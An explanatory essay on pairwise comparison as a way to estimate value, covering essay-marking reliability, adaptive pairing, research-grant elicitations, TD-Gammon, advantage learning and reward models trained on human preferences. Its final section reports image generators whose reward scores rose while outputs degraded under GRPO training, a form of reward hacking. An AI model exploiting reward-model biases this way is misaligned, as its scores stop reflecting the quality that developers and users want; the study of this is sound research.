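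*Split-halves reliability* measures agreement more directly. The researcher divides the judges at random into two groups, fits the model to each group's verdicts and correlates the two sets of values. She repeats this 100 or 1,000 times with different groups and takes the average. This average underestimates the reliability of the full set of verdicts, because each group supplies only half of them. One correction turns a correlation of ρ into 2ρ/(1 + ρ), so 0.70 becomes 0.82, but the reasoning behind it applies to tests made up of separate questions.

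In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) calculated both coefficients for 101 sets of comparisons from a range of fields. They conclude that scale separation reliability can stand in for the agreement between separate groups of judges, but recommend raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8.

Even a high reliability coefficient is a poor guide to how accurately markers can rank essays of nearly equal quality. Suppose the true marks in a set of essays have a standard deviation of 15 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is then 225/250, or 0.90. If the errors are independent, two essays that deserve 71 and 74 will still come out in the wrong order about 34 times in 100. The coefficient is high because most pairs in the set are much further apart than these two. Adding some very good and very bad essays would raise it further without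 making the close pairs any easier to rank.

### Comparisons per script and the time they take

An earlier meta-analysis, which Kinnear and colleagues describe, covered 49 educational assessments. On average, 29 judges made 817 comparisons of 84 scripts. Among the features of these assessments that Kinnear and colleagues discuss, only the number of comparisons per script had a significant relationship with reliability. Each script had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. From their larger collection, Kinnear and colleagues conclude that ten comparisons for every item are generally enough, which they call a more lenient guideline than earlier ones. (If this counts the pairs that a researcher collects, each item appears 20 times.)

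Whether comparing scripts saves time depends on how reliable ordinary marks are. Suppose two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6. The usual formula for averaging judges then gives the number of ordinary marks each script would need to match the reliability of comparison. Each comparison involves two scripts, so the number of comparisons per script is half the number of times each script appears.

| Target reliability | Comparisons per script | Ordinary marks per script | Comparing saves time if one comparison takes less than |
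| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 5 to 7 | 1.6 | 22–31% of the time for one mark |
| 0.90 | 13 to 18.5 | 6 | 32–46% of the time for one mark |

If an examiner needs ten minutes to mark an essay, comparing is the quicker way to reach 0.90 only if a judge can compare two essays in less than about three to five minutes. That seems possible for short essays. But if examiners' marks have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for short answers with a precise mark scheme, a single mark already reaches 0.90, and a judge would have to compare two scripts in well under a minute for comparing to be quicker. The comparison figures in the table are averages over very different assessments, so an exam board would need to run a trial with its own scripts before relying on them.

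### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

A verdict is most informative about the gap between two scripts when they are nearly equal, so showing judges pairs with an obvious winner seems wasteful. *Adaptive comparative judgment* tries to avoid this by using earlier verdicts to choose the next pairs, so that judges more often compare scripts with similar estimated values. Its advocates have repeatedly claimed very high reliability, often higher than that of ordinary marking, from far fewer comparisons than random pairing needs.

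Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability coefficient. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 essays are equally good and a coin toss decides every verdict.

1. In the first round, each essay takes part in one comparison, so 50 essays win and 50 lose.
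2. The program now estimates that the winners are better, so it mostly compares winners with winners and losers with losers. Suppose that over the next ten rounds only one pair in ten includes an essay from each group. That makes 50 mixed pairs, and the first-round winners win about 25 of them.
3. Including the first round, the first-round winners have won 75 of their 100 comparisons with first-round losers. A Bradley–Terry model that gives each group a single value estimates the gap between them at ln(75/25), or 1.10.
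4. With random pairing, about half the later pairs would have been mixed. The first-round winners would have won about 58 percent of roughly 300 comparisons with first-round losers, and the estimated gap would have been 0.33.

Both designs use 550 comparisons, but adaptive pairing makes the imaginary gap more than three times as large. The lucky essays keep their high values because the program seldom compares them with the unlucky ones again. The same thing can then happen within each group, as the program separates essays that have won twice from those that have won once.

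This stretching increases SD² in the formula for reliability. The standard errors stay small because the program chooses pairs that look evenly matched, and such pairs provide the most information under the model. An essay that appears in 16 such comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5, so its squared error is about 0.25. With random pairing, the variance of the essays' estimated values would also be about 0.25, and the coefficient would be close to zero. When adaptive pairing stretches the variance to 1.25, the coefficient rises to 0.8.

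Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this with real English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97, and comparing every possible pair in a subset of the essays gave 0.82. A separate study without adaptive pairing gave 0.70. Taken literally, a reliability of 0.97 means error makes up 3 percent of the variance in the essays' values, and 0.82 means it makes up 18 percent.

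Vitello and Bramley also compared both scales with marks from the principal examiner. The scale from the non-adaptive study correlated slightly more strongly with these marks, both for the essay the judges had read and for a different essay. So the adaptive design, with a reliability of 0.97, apparently ranked the essays no better than the non-adaptive design, with a reliability of 0.70.

Adaptive pairing can also change the order of the scripts. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive pairing can greatly increase the bias in the estimated values, and that current methods of limiting extreme values don't solve the problem. Digital Assess, which runs an adaptive system, made its pairing less adaptive because of concern about inflated reliability. No More Marking, where Wheadon worked, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

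The flaw doesn't affect assessments that pair scripts at random, but it removes much of the evidence that comparing is far more reliable than marking. It also complicates the advice to compare options that are close in value, because a program can only pick pairs whose estimated values are close, and early in an assessment those estimates are mostly noise.

### More judgments or better ones

Comparative marking often looks better than marking by one examiner, but it also has more people read each essay. Benton and Gallacher tested how much this matters, using English essays from GCSEs, the exams that students in England take at about 16. They took essays that examiners had both compared and marked several times, and checked how well each set of results predicted the same students' achievement in other assessments. Marks predicted it better when several examiners had marked each essay, and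 better still when a statistical model had adjusted the marks. Benton and Gallacher concluded that the number of judgments per essay and the statistical model could explain any advantage of comparing. Placing two essays side by side didn't seem to make the judgments more valid. This fits the theory, since essays by different students share few of the features that cause a judge's errors.

### Preferences that all the judges share

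If every judge rewards neat layout or length, that shared preference raises the reliability coefficient just as real differences in quality do. Suppose the variance in the essays' quality is 100, the judges' shared preference for length, which is unrelated to quality here, adds 50, and random error adds another 50. The reliability is 150/200, or 0.75, and the correlation between the essays' scores and their quality is 0.71. If the judges stopped rewarding length, the reliability would fall to 0.67, but the correlation with quality would rise to 0.82.

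Comparative judges usually give a single overall verdict without a detailed mark scheme, which may leave more room for surface features to influence them, though a mark scheme can reward those features too. Buckley and Kimbell, in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, argue that much research on the adaptive version focuses on algorithms and technical feasibility and leaves the judges' thinking largely implicit. High reliability can't fill that gap, because it doesn't show what the judges agree about.

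A researcher could test for a particular bias, such as a preference for neatness, by making two copies of one essay that differ only in layout or handwriting. Separate groups of judges would each compare one of the copies with the same set of other essays. If the neater copy wins more often, the judges are rewarding neatness. The researcher doesn't need to know the essay's true mark to run this test.

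### Fifteen pieces of research

Judging which of two pieces of work is better may be enough for ranking students, but a donor also wants to know how much better one project is than another. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and some of them advise on large grants. In 2022 Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), tried to measure what members of this movement thought research was worth.

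Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers to compare 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using an app that showed two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022), a follow-up on the statistics, explains that this question is appealing because it is more concrete than asking what a work is worth.

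The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders, with a few exceptions. For example, one researcher rated a piece he had written much more highly than the others did. But they disagreed greatly about how much more valuable some works were than others. One researcher judged the most valuable work to be about 100,000 times as valuable as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion.

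Researchers also contradicted themselves. One said that work M was twice as valuable as L, L was 100 times as valuable as K, and K was twice as valuable as J. Multiplying these ratios makes M 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Another researcher took particular care to be consistent, and mostly was, but his answers for one pair of works gave a ratio of either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

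None of the researchers' answers ran in a cycle, but the app's sorting method made cycles impossible, so their absence isn't evidence of consistency.

Multiplying several ratios together can produce a large error. Suppose each judgment is typically wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent. In a chain of 14 comparisons linking 15 works, the ratio between the first and last works will typically be wrong by a factor of about 60. Comparing similar works may make each judgment easier, but getting from a forum comment to Shannon's paper then takes more steps.

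Very wide ranges aren't necessarily mistakes. In a discussion of the results, a commenter defended a ratio of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of AI. He estimated that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Those factors multiply to 100 billion, but if each is wrong by a factor of 10 in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Another commenter doubted that his own intuitions about a work's effects were useful without long thought, because most of the value of research depends on a few specific consequences.

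Sempere had expected the estimates to be consistent enough to serve as a unit of research value. He concluded that individual estimates, even from respected researchers, are probably very noisy and often inaccurate. He also became more sceptical that either an individual or an average opinion could be a good best guess. He suspected that people who fund research have equally inconsistent preferences, though he didn't test any of them. More time might have helped, since most participants spent only about an hour.

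### Nine grants, estimated twice

Sempere then tried a more careful procedure in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). He asked six researchers to value nine grants by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. They gave ranges instead of single numbers. A range of "1 to 10" meant they were 90 percent confident that the ratio of two grants' values lay between 1 and 10.

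Most participants estimated the grants' values by two methods. In the first, they used the app to compare pairs of grants. In the second, they grouped the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. One participant found the second method painful.

The two methods often gave incompatible answers. Five researchers completed both, which produced 45 pairs of ranges, each pair for the same grant. In 19 pairs the ranges did not overlap, which surprised Sempere.

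After seeing both sets of answers, the researchers gave new estimates, then discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. This time they divided about 100 units of value among the grants, which some found easier than comparing pairs. Their final ranges mostly overlapped, but one researcher's range for the first grant, 0.1 to 1,000, was so wide that it would overlap with almost any other.

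Discussion may have improved the estimates, because a researcher who knew a grant well could tell the others about it. It may also have made the researchers conform. Sempere calls the convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy, and suggests checking it against estimates from a group that hadn't taken part.

The exercise took 20 to 40 hours in total, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere concluded that the procedures might suit rapid evaluations or help identify disagreements. For important decisions, he recommended explicitly modelling how a grant would have its effect.

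That alternative is noisy too. Sempere made a quick, illustrative estimate of how far one grant recipient had reduced the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. He got 0.081 percentage points using single numbers and 0.52 using ranges. The single numbers he lists actually multiply to 0.16, twice his stated result. This supports his case for explicit models, because readers can find such an error in a calculation but have no working to check behind an intuitive ratio of 33. But the experiment doesn't show that explicit models are more accurate, because the researchers didn't use them.

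### When a ratio is better known than either value

Sempere thought ratios might still be a promising way to record estimates even if they were not a promising way to collect people's opinions. QURI developed this idea in *Relative value functions* (2023), arguing that people can know the ratio of two values well even when they know almost nothing about either value alone.

In QURI's example, someone estimates that giving $1 to an average person is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, so giving $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. The estimator is sure that $5 is worth slightly less than five times as much as $1, say 4.8 to 5 times. But a reader who sees only the two ranges and treats them as unrelated would think there is about a one in three chance that $1 is worth more than $5, and that $5 could be worth anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000 times as much as $1.

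Nearly all the error is shared, because it comes from uncertainty about how much health a dollar buys, which affects both estimates equally. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so the formula for the error of a difference applies. If the errors in the logarithms follow bell curves, QURI's ranges imply a correlation of more than 0.99999 between them.

QURI therefore proposes to store estimates as a program that takes any two items and returns a range for the ratio of their values. To compare two sums of money and two risks of death, for example, the estimator enters only the ratio between the sums, the ratio between the risks, and one very uncertain conversion from money to risk. The program calculates the other ratios. It reuses the same random samples wherever a quantity appears, so shared uncertainty cancels when one value is divided by the other.

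A commenter pointed out that the resulting table is compatible with a single unit of value, since one row can generate the rest. QURI replied that this works only if the row also includes the correlations between the uncertainties, which almost nobody records in practice. Relative value functions are thus useful mainly because they preserve information about shared error that a list of separate ranges would lose, but they don't make anyone's judgments more accurate.

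Another objection was that people's ratios would contradict one another. For example, someone might value an apple and a banana at five cherries each but also think an apple is worth two bananas. QURI replied that a program can easily produce consistent tables. This is true, but if the estimator's opinions are inconsistent, the program only keeps her from noticing.

The dollar example is also unusually favourable, because everyone knows how many dollars there are in $5. Two papers on the same disease share uncertainty about how much the disease matters, so the ratio of their values should be better known than either value, but it still has to be estimated. QURI gives no measurements of how much error such estimates share, and Sempere's researchers often couldn't settle on a ratio themselves. However, his 15 works were very different, so they weren't a good test of QURI's claim about similar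 items.

Ratios also fail when values may be zero or negative. Sempere had trouble averaging his researchers' answers because some of them thought that certain grants had done harm. QURI describes two people who agree on the ratio between the values of two meat-substitute projects, although one believes both projects help the world and the other believes both harm it. The ratio would be useful to someone who had to fund one of the projects, but not to someone who could also keep the money.

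### What judges' contradictions reveal

If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. If a researcher puts a ratio at 400 by one route and at 33 by another, at least one answer is wrong by a factor of 3.5 or more. For the researcher whose answers were 10 and 50,000, the factor is at least 71.

The ranges for the nine grants allow a similar calculation. If 90 percent ranges contain the true value 90 percent of the time, at least one range in a pair will miss it in no more than 20 percent of cases. Two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain the true value, so on average no more than 20 percent of pairs should fail to overlap. In Sempere's experiment, 42 percent of pairs didn't overlap. Some participants occasionally gave 80 percent ranges, but even if they had all done so every time, the limit would have been 40 percent. The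 participants were probably too confident, which was also Sempere's impression.

Consistent judgments can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. A more informative test is whether judgments predict something the judges haven't seen. Vitello and Bramley compared judgments with the examiner's mark for a different essay, and Benton and Gallacher compared them with other assessments of the same students. An essay's accidental features, such as a topic the judges happened to like, are less likely to affect a second piece of work. But if a student writes neatly in both pieces, and the judges of each reward neatness, the prediction will succeed for the wrong reason.

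## Evidence from programs that estimate the value of moves

A researcher can estimate the value of a position in a board game by having a program play it to the end many times, whereas nobody knows the true value of an essay or a research grant. Game programs also have to choose between moves that are often nearly equal, so they are useful for testing whether an estimator with large errors can still rank options correctly.

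### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board. A win earns one point, or two if the opponent has not yet taken any checkers off the board. A player has about 20 legal moves for each roll. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned to estimate a position's *equity*, the number of points a player can expect to win from it.

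TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, starting with random play. After each move, training shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The program chose each move by estimating the equity of every position it could reach and picking the position with the highest estimate.

The first version lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players, and the second lost 7 over 38. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Luck alone could shift the total of 40 games by 6 points or more, so that result doesn't prove that the program was Robertie's equal. But he judged from its play that it was extremely close to the best human players.

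However, Tesauro reports that its estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often requires telling apart moves that differ by much less. He had earlier written in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that such networks were accurate to about 10 percent, while the best move and the alternatives usually differed by 1 percent or less.

Tesauro attributes the good play to a high correlation between the errors in the network's estimates. All the positions a player can reach with one roll differ only slightly from the current one, and a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. If the network overrates one candidate by a tenth of a point, it overrates the others by about the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

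The program scored each position separately. Subtracting one score from the other was enough to cancel error, because the same estimator produced both scores and treated similar positions alike. A trained network also gives the same position the same score every time, whereas a person marking the same essay twice might not.

### How much of the error had to cancel

Suppose the errors in a program's value estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and two moves differ in true value by 0.01. If the errors were independent, the program would pick the better move 53 percent of the time. For the program to pick it 90 percent of the time, the errors for the two moves would need a correlation of about 0.997.

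Good play alone doesn't prove that the correlation was so high, because a program that confuses two moves 0.01 apart loses only 0.01 points. But independent errors would also make the program choose much worse moves. Suppose each roll offers 20 moves whose equities are spaced 0.01 apart. A program with independent errors of 0.1 would lose about 0.04 points per move on average, or about 1 point over the roughly 25 moves a player makes in a game. The first version of TD-Gammon lost about a quarter of a point per game. Unless the moves were usually much closer together than 0.01, its errors must have been correlated.

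Tesauro did not measure the correlation, and he says only that it "seems to come from" the network's treatment of similar positions. He could have measured it with *rollouts*, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. Subtracting each candidate move's rollout average from the network's estimate would have given the network's errors, and he could then have calculated their correlation. Each rollout would have needed many games, because if the result of one game has a standard deviation of 1 point, even an average over 10,000 games has a standard error of 0.01 points.

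Experts' use of rollouts provides some indirect evidence that comparing similar options reduces error. They trusted rollouts by programs of only intermediate strength when choosing between moves, but trusted them less for doubling decisions. In backgammon, a player can offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede. The decision to double depends on whether the equity of one position is above a threshold, so there is no second estimate whose error could cancel the error in the first. If a weak program misplays both candidate positions in the same way, its rollouts will rank the moves correctly and still give the wrong equity. The experts' experience fits this account, although Tesauro doesn't make the connection and reports only their general opinion.

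Rollouts also gave an example of experts agreeing without being right. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by moving one checker to a particular exposed point. In 1992, a rollout by TD-Gammon favoured a different move. A few top players did well with it in tournaments, and by 1995 nearly everyone had switched. The evidence for the new move came partly from the program's own play, but at least one of the two near-unanimous opinions was wrong.

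### Training on relative scores

Tesauro had worried about close alternatives years earlier, when he trained networks on his own judgments. Tesauro and Sejnowski's *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* used 3,202 positions in which Tesauro had scored some of the legal moves from −100 to +100, with +100 for the best possible move. These scores rated each move relative to the alternatives, not the resulting position. The researchers expected relative scores to make the network more sensitive to small differences and to match how people think about moves.

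Their best network won 59 percent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program. They did not train a comparison network on absolute scores, so the result can't show that relative scores helped. The changes they did test had large effects. For example, removing a few hand-designed features from the network's input reduced the win rate to about 41 percent.

Even with relative scores, scoring every legal move was too much work, so most moves had no score. The researchers skipped most of these moves in training and gave the rest random scores between −65 and +35. The range leaned negative because a move that Tesauro hadn't scored was probably bad. Training without these random scores reduced the win rate to 45 percent.

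### Training on pairs of moves

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro replaced the scores with comparisons. He played both sides of 400 games and recorded the moves he chose. He then trained the network to take two of the positions he could have reached and output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. Each recorded choice among 20 moves gave 19 comparisons, because he counted the chosen move as better than each of the others. He no longer had to score any moves or give the network random scores.

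A network that compares two positions could produce cycles, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Its result could also change when the two positions are entered in the opposite order. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. This is the structure of the Bradley–Terry model, with values calculated from the features of a position. Developers of AI systems now train reward models on human judgments in much the same way.

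| Test | Trained on relative scores | Trained on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with Tesauro's choices, main category of positions | 58% | 65% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% of 500 | 64% of 2,000 |
| Games won against Tesauro | 35% of 100 | 42% of 400 |

Training on pairs did better on all three measures, with about 300 adjustable weights in the main network compared with 8,000 in the network trained on relative scores. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one against Gammontool about 4 times in 100. The other two differences are less certain because the tests were smaller. Tesauro used 200 test positions in each category. In four categories of specialised positions, agreement rose by 6 percentage points in two and hardly changed in the others.

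These results don't isolate the effect of comparing moves. The networks trained on pairs also used a simpler description of the board, and they learned from real information about the unchosen moves, while the older networks learned from random scores. Tesauro acknowledges that removing the random scores may explain part of a drop in serious blunders. A fairer test would have trained one network on careful scores for every move, but avoiding the work of scoring them was one of his main reasons for using pairs.

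Tesauro also says that each half of the network provides an absolute evaluation of a position, which he considered important for doubling. This claim seems too strong, because each training pair shows which of two moves is better but not whether the player is winning, so the comparisons don't give the scale a fixed zero.

A later experiment favoured an absolute target. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro compared two kinds of network that used the same description of the board. One kind learned from self-play to estimate the chance of winning, and the other was trained on his expert preferences. The best self-play network won 66.2 percent of its games against Gammontool, and the best preference-trained network won 59.4 percent. The self-play network also won 55 percent of 10,000 games between the two.

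The two kinds of training also used very different data. The preferences came from about 15,000 positions, while the largest self-play network learned from 200,000 games and their actual results. The experiment therefore can't show that absolute targets are better than comparisons, only that a program can become good at choosing between close alternatives without learning from comparisons.

### Why frequent decisions shrink the gap

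Backgammon positions may differ by only 1 percent, but the gaps are much smaller in other tasks studied in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. An *action value* is the total reward a program can expect from taking an action and then following its usual strategy. The *state value* is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the strategy chooses each action. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the state value, and the *action gap* is the difference between the two highest action values. If the strategy chooses equally often between two actions worth 15.02 and 14.98, the state value is 15, the advantages are +0.02 and −0.02, and the action gap is 0.04.

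*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) explains why the gap between the values of different actions shrinks when a program makes decisions more often. Suppose a program steers a car once a second, on a journey worth 100 points, and one wrong choice loses 1 point. If it steers 100 times a second, a wrong choice lasts a hundredth as long and loses about 0.01 points, while the journey is still worth 100. An error of 0.1 points in the value of only one action would be harmless at one decision a second, but at 100 decisions a second it is ten times the gap.

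To address this, Baird stored the state value and the advantages separately, so an error in the state value affects every action equally and can't change their order. He also divided each advantage by the length of the time step, so that they stay roughly the same size however short the step becomes. The division alone wouldn't improve the ranking of noisy estimates, because it enlarges the noise as much as the gap between actions.

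He tested this on a simple control problem, in which a program moves a point towards zero and pays a penalty for distance and speed. He counted the time steps that each method needed to learn the best strategy to within 0.001:

| Length of time step | Learning action values | Learning advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
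| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |

At the shortest time step tested with both methods, learning advantages was more than 160,000 times faster than learning action values. Noise in the rewards also slowed it less. With a time step of 0.1, the two methods took almost the same number of steps without noise, but at the highest noise level tested, learning took 1,902 steps with advantages and 13,183 with action values.

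Baird's test problem suited his method because the program's formulas could represent the right answer exactly and he picked a new random state at every step. A real robot that made 10,000 decisions a second would hardly have moved after 216 of them, so it could not learn so quickly. The slowdown in learning action values also occurs in other problems. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf found that learning action values failed to settle on an answer when time steps were short, while advantage updating succeeded at every length. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that this failure occurs in a general setting and extends advantage updating to deep neural networks.

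Random events make the problem worse. Running two simulations on the same random numbers can make the noise shrink as fast as the gap, but *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) proves that some environments don't allow this. In these environments, making the time step 100 times shorter makes the gap between the actions' average results about 100 times smaller. But the typical difference between individual results becomes only about 10 times smaller, even with the best possible pairing of random outcomes. A program would then need about 100 times as many trials to rank the actions as reliably. Wiltzer and his colleagues designed a method for such cases, and it made better decisions at high frequencies in simulated options trading.

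### Action gaps in video games

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, after a standard network was trained on the Atari game Seaquest, its two best action values differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. The gap was less than 0.3 percent of the state value. If each action value had an independent error of 1 percent, the program would put the two actions in the right order about 57 times in 100.

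Both figures are the network's own estimates, so they don't show how far apart the actions' true values were or how often the network ranked the actions wrongly. An average can also hide a few large gaps among many tiny ones. In Enduro, a driving game that Wang and his co-authors describe, steering hardly matters on an empty road but matters a great deal when a car is just ahead.

Their *dueling network* separates the shared part of the estimates from the rest. One branch of the network estimates the state value V and another estimates an advantage A for each action. The network then combines them:

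action value = V + (A − average A)

As in Baird's method, errors in V cancel when the program compares two actions, but errors in A remain. The network has to subtract the average A. Otherwise it could add 5 to V and take 5 from every A without changing any action value, so neither V nor A would have a definite meaning.

The dueling network scored higher than an ordinary network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games. The advantage seems to come at least partly from learning state values more efficiently. An ordinary network adjusts its estimate for only one action after each experience, while the dueling network also adjusts its estimate of the state's value, V, which all the actions share. In a simple maze, the two designs learned about equally fast with 5 actions, but the dueling network was more accurate when Wang and colleagues added actions that did nothing. They also say that the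 design makes noise less likely to change the order of the actions. They didn't measure how often either network put actions in the wrong order, so it's unclear how much this contributed to the higher game scores.

### When smaller errors give a worse order

It is natural to assume that a program with more accurate values will make better choices. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, give a counterexample with two states whose true values are 10 and 5. The table shows their two sets of estimates and a third that extends the example:

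| Estimates | Squared error for each state | Estimated gap (true gap is 5) | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 and 0 | 25 | 15 | Right |
| 7 and 8 | 9 | −1 | Wrong |
| 20 and 15 | 100 | 5 | Right |

Only the sign of the gap matters for choosing between the two states, and the second set, though the most accurate, is the only one that gets the sign wrong. In the third set, both states have the same error, so it cancels. In the first set, none of the error cancels, but it exaggerates the true difference instead of reversing it. Measuring the error in the gap would still favor the second set over the first, because the second misses the gap by 6 and the first by 10.

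Weaver and Baxter then built a system in which training itself causes this problem. A program moves between states A and B and earns a reward only when it stays in B. B is worth 1.44 and A is worth 0.64, so the program should always try to reach B. But it can store only one number, *w*, and must estimate A's value as 2*w* and B's as *w*, so it ranks B first only if *w* is negative. When *w* starts at −10, the estimates are −20 for A and −10 for B, which are far from the true values but in the right order. Training to reduce the squared error moves *w* to 0.88, which gives 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B. These estimates are much closer to the true values, but they rank A first, so the program makes the wrong choice.

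They chose the formula to produce this failure, but found something similar in backgammon. They trained simple networks by self-play, using the same basic method as TD-Gammon but without the intermediate layer that lets a network combine features in complex ways. In about half the runs, performance rose, fell noticeably and then recovered.

To test whether value estimates got worse as play declined, researchers took a network from a run where play had declined and trained a copy to predict the results of the original's play. They measured the copy's error on 2,000 positions, playing out each one 200 times. The copy's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 46 percent to 30 percent. Its error rose at first, then fell by half while its play kept getting worse.

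This is one run with a simple network, and the self-play networks eventually recovered. But it shows that errors don't always cancel as they did in TD-Gammon, even in the same game. Training can reduce the total error by removing error that the candidate moves shared, which did not affect the choice between them, while adding a smaller error that affects only some of them.

### Learning from state differences

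To fix this, Weaver and Baxter trained on the difference between sibling states, their term for two states that the program could reach from the same state. In the two-state system, this method moved *w* from 0.88 to about −0.98 and restored the right order. They also tried it on a simulated gymnast swinging from a bar, where the program could learn only a fairly good strategy or its exact opposite. The program learned the opposite with ordinary training and the good strategy when trained on differences.

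The method can also fail because the program observes only what happens after the option it takes. Its training target is the better state's value minus the worse state's value, each multiplied by the chance of going there. If the states are worth 10 and 5 and the program reaches each half the time, the target is 5 − 2.5, or 2.5, which has the right sign. If it reaches the worse state 80 percent of the time, the target is 2 − 4, or −2, and training reinforces the mistake. Weaver and Baxter note that the sign is always right when the program already goes to the better state more often than the worse one.

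The choice of pairs matters too. An earlier method, differential training, runs two copies of a system independently and learns from the difference between the states they happen to be in. Weaver and Baxter describe a system with three states, A, B and C, where the program only has to choose between A and C. The system spends half its time in B, so most of the informative pairs include B. The program can again store only one number, and fitting the pairs with B makes it wrongly rank A above C. It ranks them correctly if it trains only on A and C.

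They designed this example to show the danger and don't claim that their method is always better. But the same problem could affect any simple model that learns from comparisons. If most of the training pairs are choices nobody will ever face, the model may fit those pairs well at the expense of the few that matter.

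## Evidence from reward models and AI judges

Developers often want an AI system to do something that no formula can score, such as giving a helpful answer or making a simulated robot do a backflip. So they ask people to compare examples of the system's behaviour, and use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how good an output is. The system then learns to earn high scores from the reward model. To save money, developers also replace people with *AI judges*, language models that score or compare outputs.

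### How comparisons train a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a program controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. People chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores to get the clip's value. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict which of two clips a person will prefer. If the clips have values of 2 and 1, it predicts that the person will prefer the first 73 percent of the time. If the person then prefers the second, training lowers the first clip's value and raises the second's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

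After training, the reward model scores one output at a time, so learning from comparisons doesn't by itself make its errors cancel. As with TD-Gammon, the errors cancel only if they are nearly the same for every output being compared.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained on 700 human comparisons did almost as well as programs trained on the true reward. Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, so all 700 took less than an hour.

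Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they had found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, though they gave no measurements of this. They also tested whether the reward model learned better from comparisons or from scores. A program, rather than people, scored each clip with its true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that score. Learning from scores worked much worse than learning from comparisons on the robotics tasks. On the Atari games, the two methods gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

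Scores may have done badly in robotics because the totals varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. The scores were exact, so the advantage of comparisons can't have come from removing human error. Kreutzer and colleagues found the opposite in translation, where simulated ratings with no human inconsistency trained a better reward estimator than simulated comparisons did. Which signal trains better therefore depends partly on how easy the scores are to predict, not only on how reliably people give them.

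### How standardizing magnifies trivial differences

In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method, the model being trained produces several outputs for the same request, and a reward model scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the corresponding output.

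| Scores in the group | Standard deviation | Standardized scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.212 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

The gaps in the second group are 30 times as large, but the standardized scores are identical. Subtracting the average removes any error that all the outputs share. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the remaining differences, which are entirely item-specific error if the outputs are equally good.

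Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute a problem in training image generators to standardizing reward scores. Scores kept rising during training while the images got worse. Training with one reward model produced oversaturated colours, and training with another produced unnaturally dark pictures. Reward models tend to give similar images similar scores, so standardizing turned tiny differences, including those caused by the reward models' own biases, into strong training signals.

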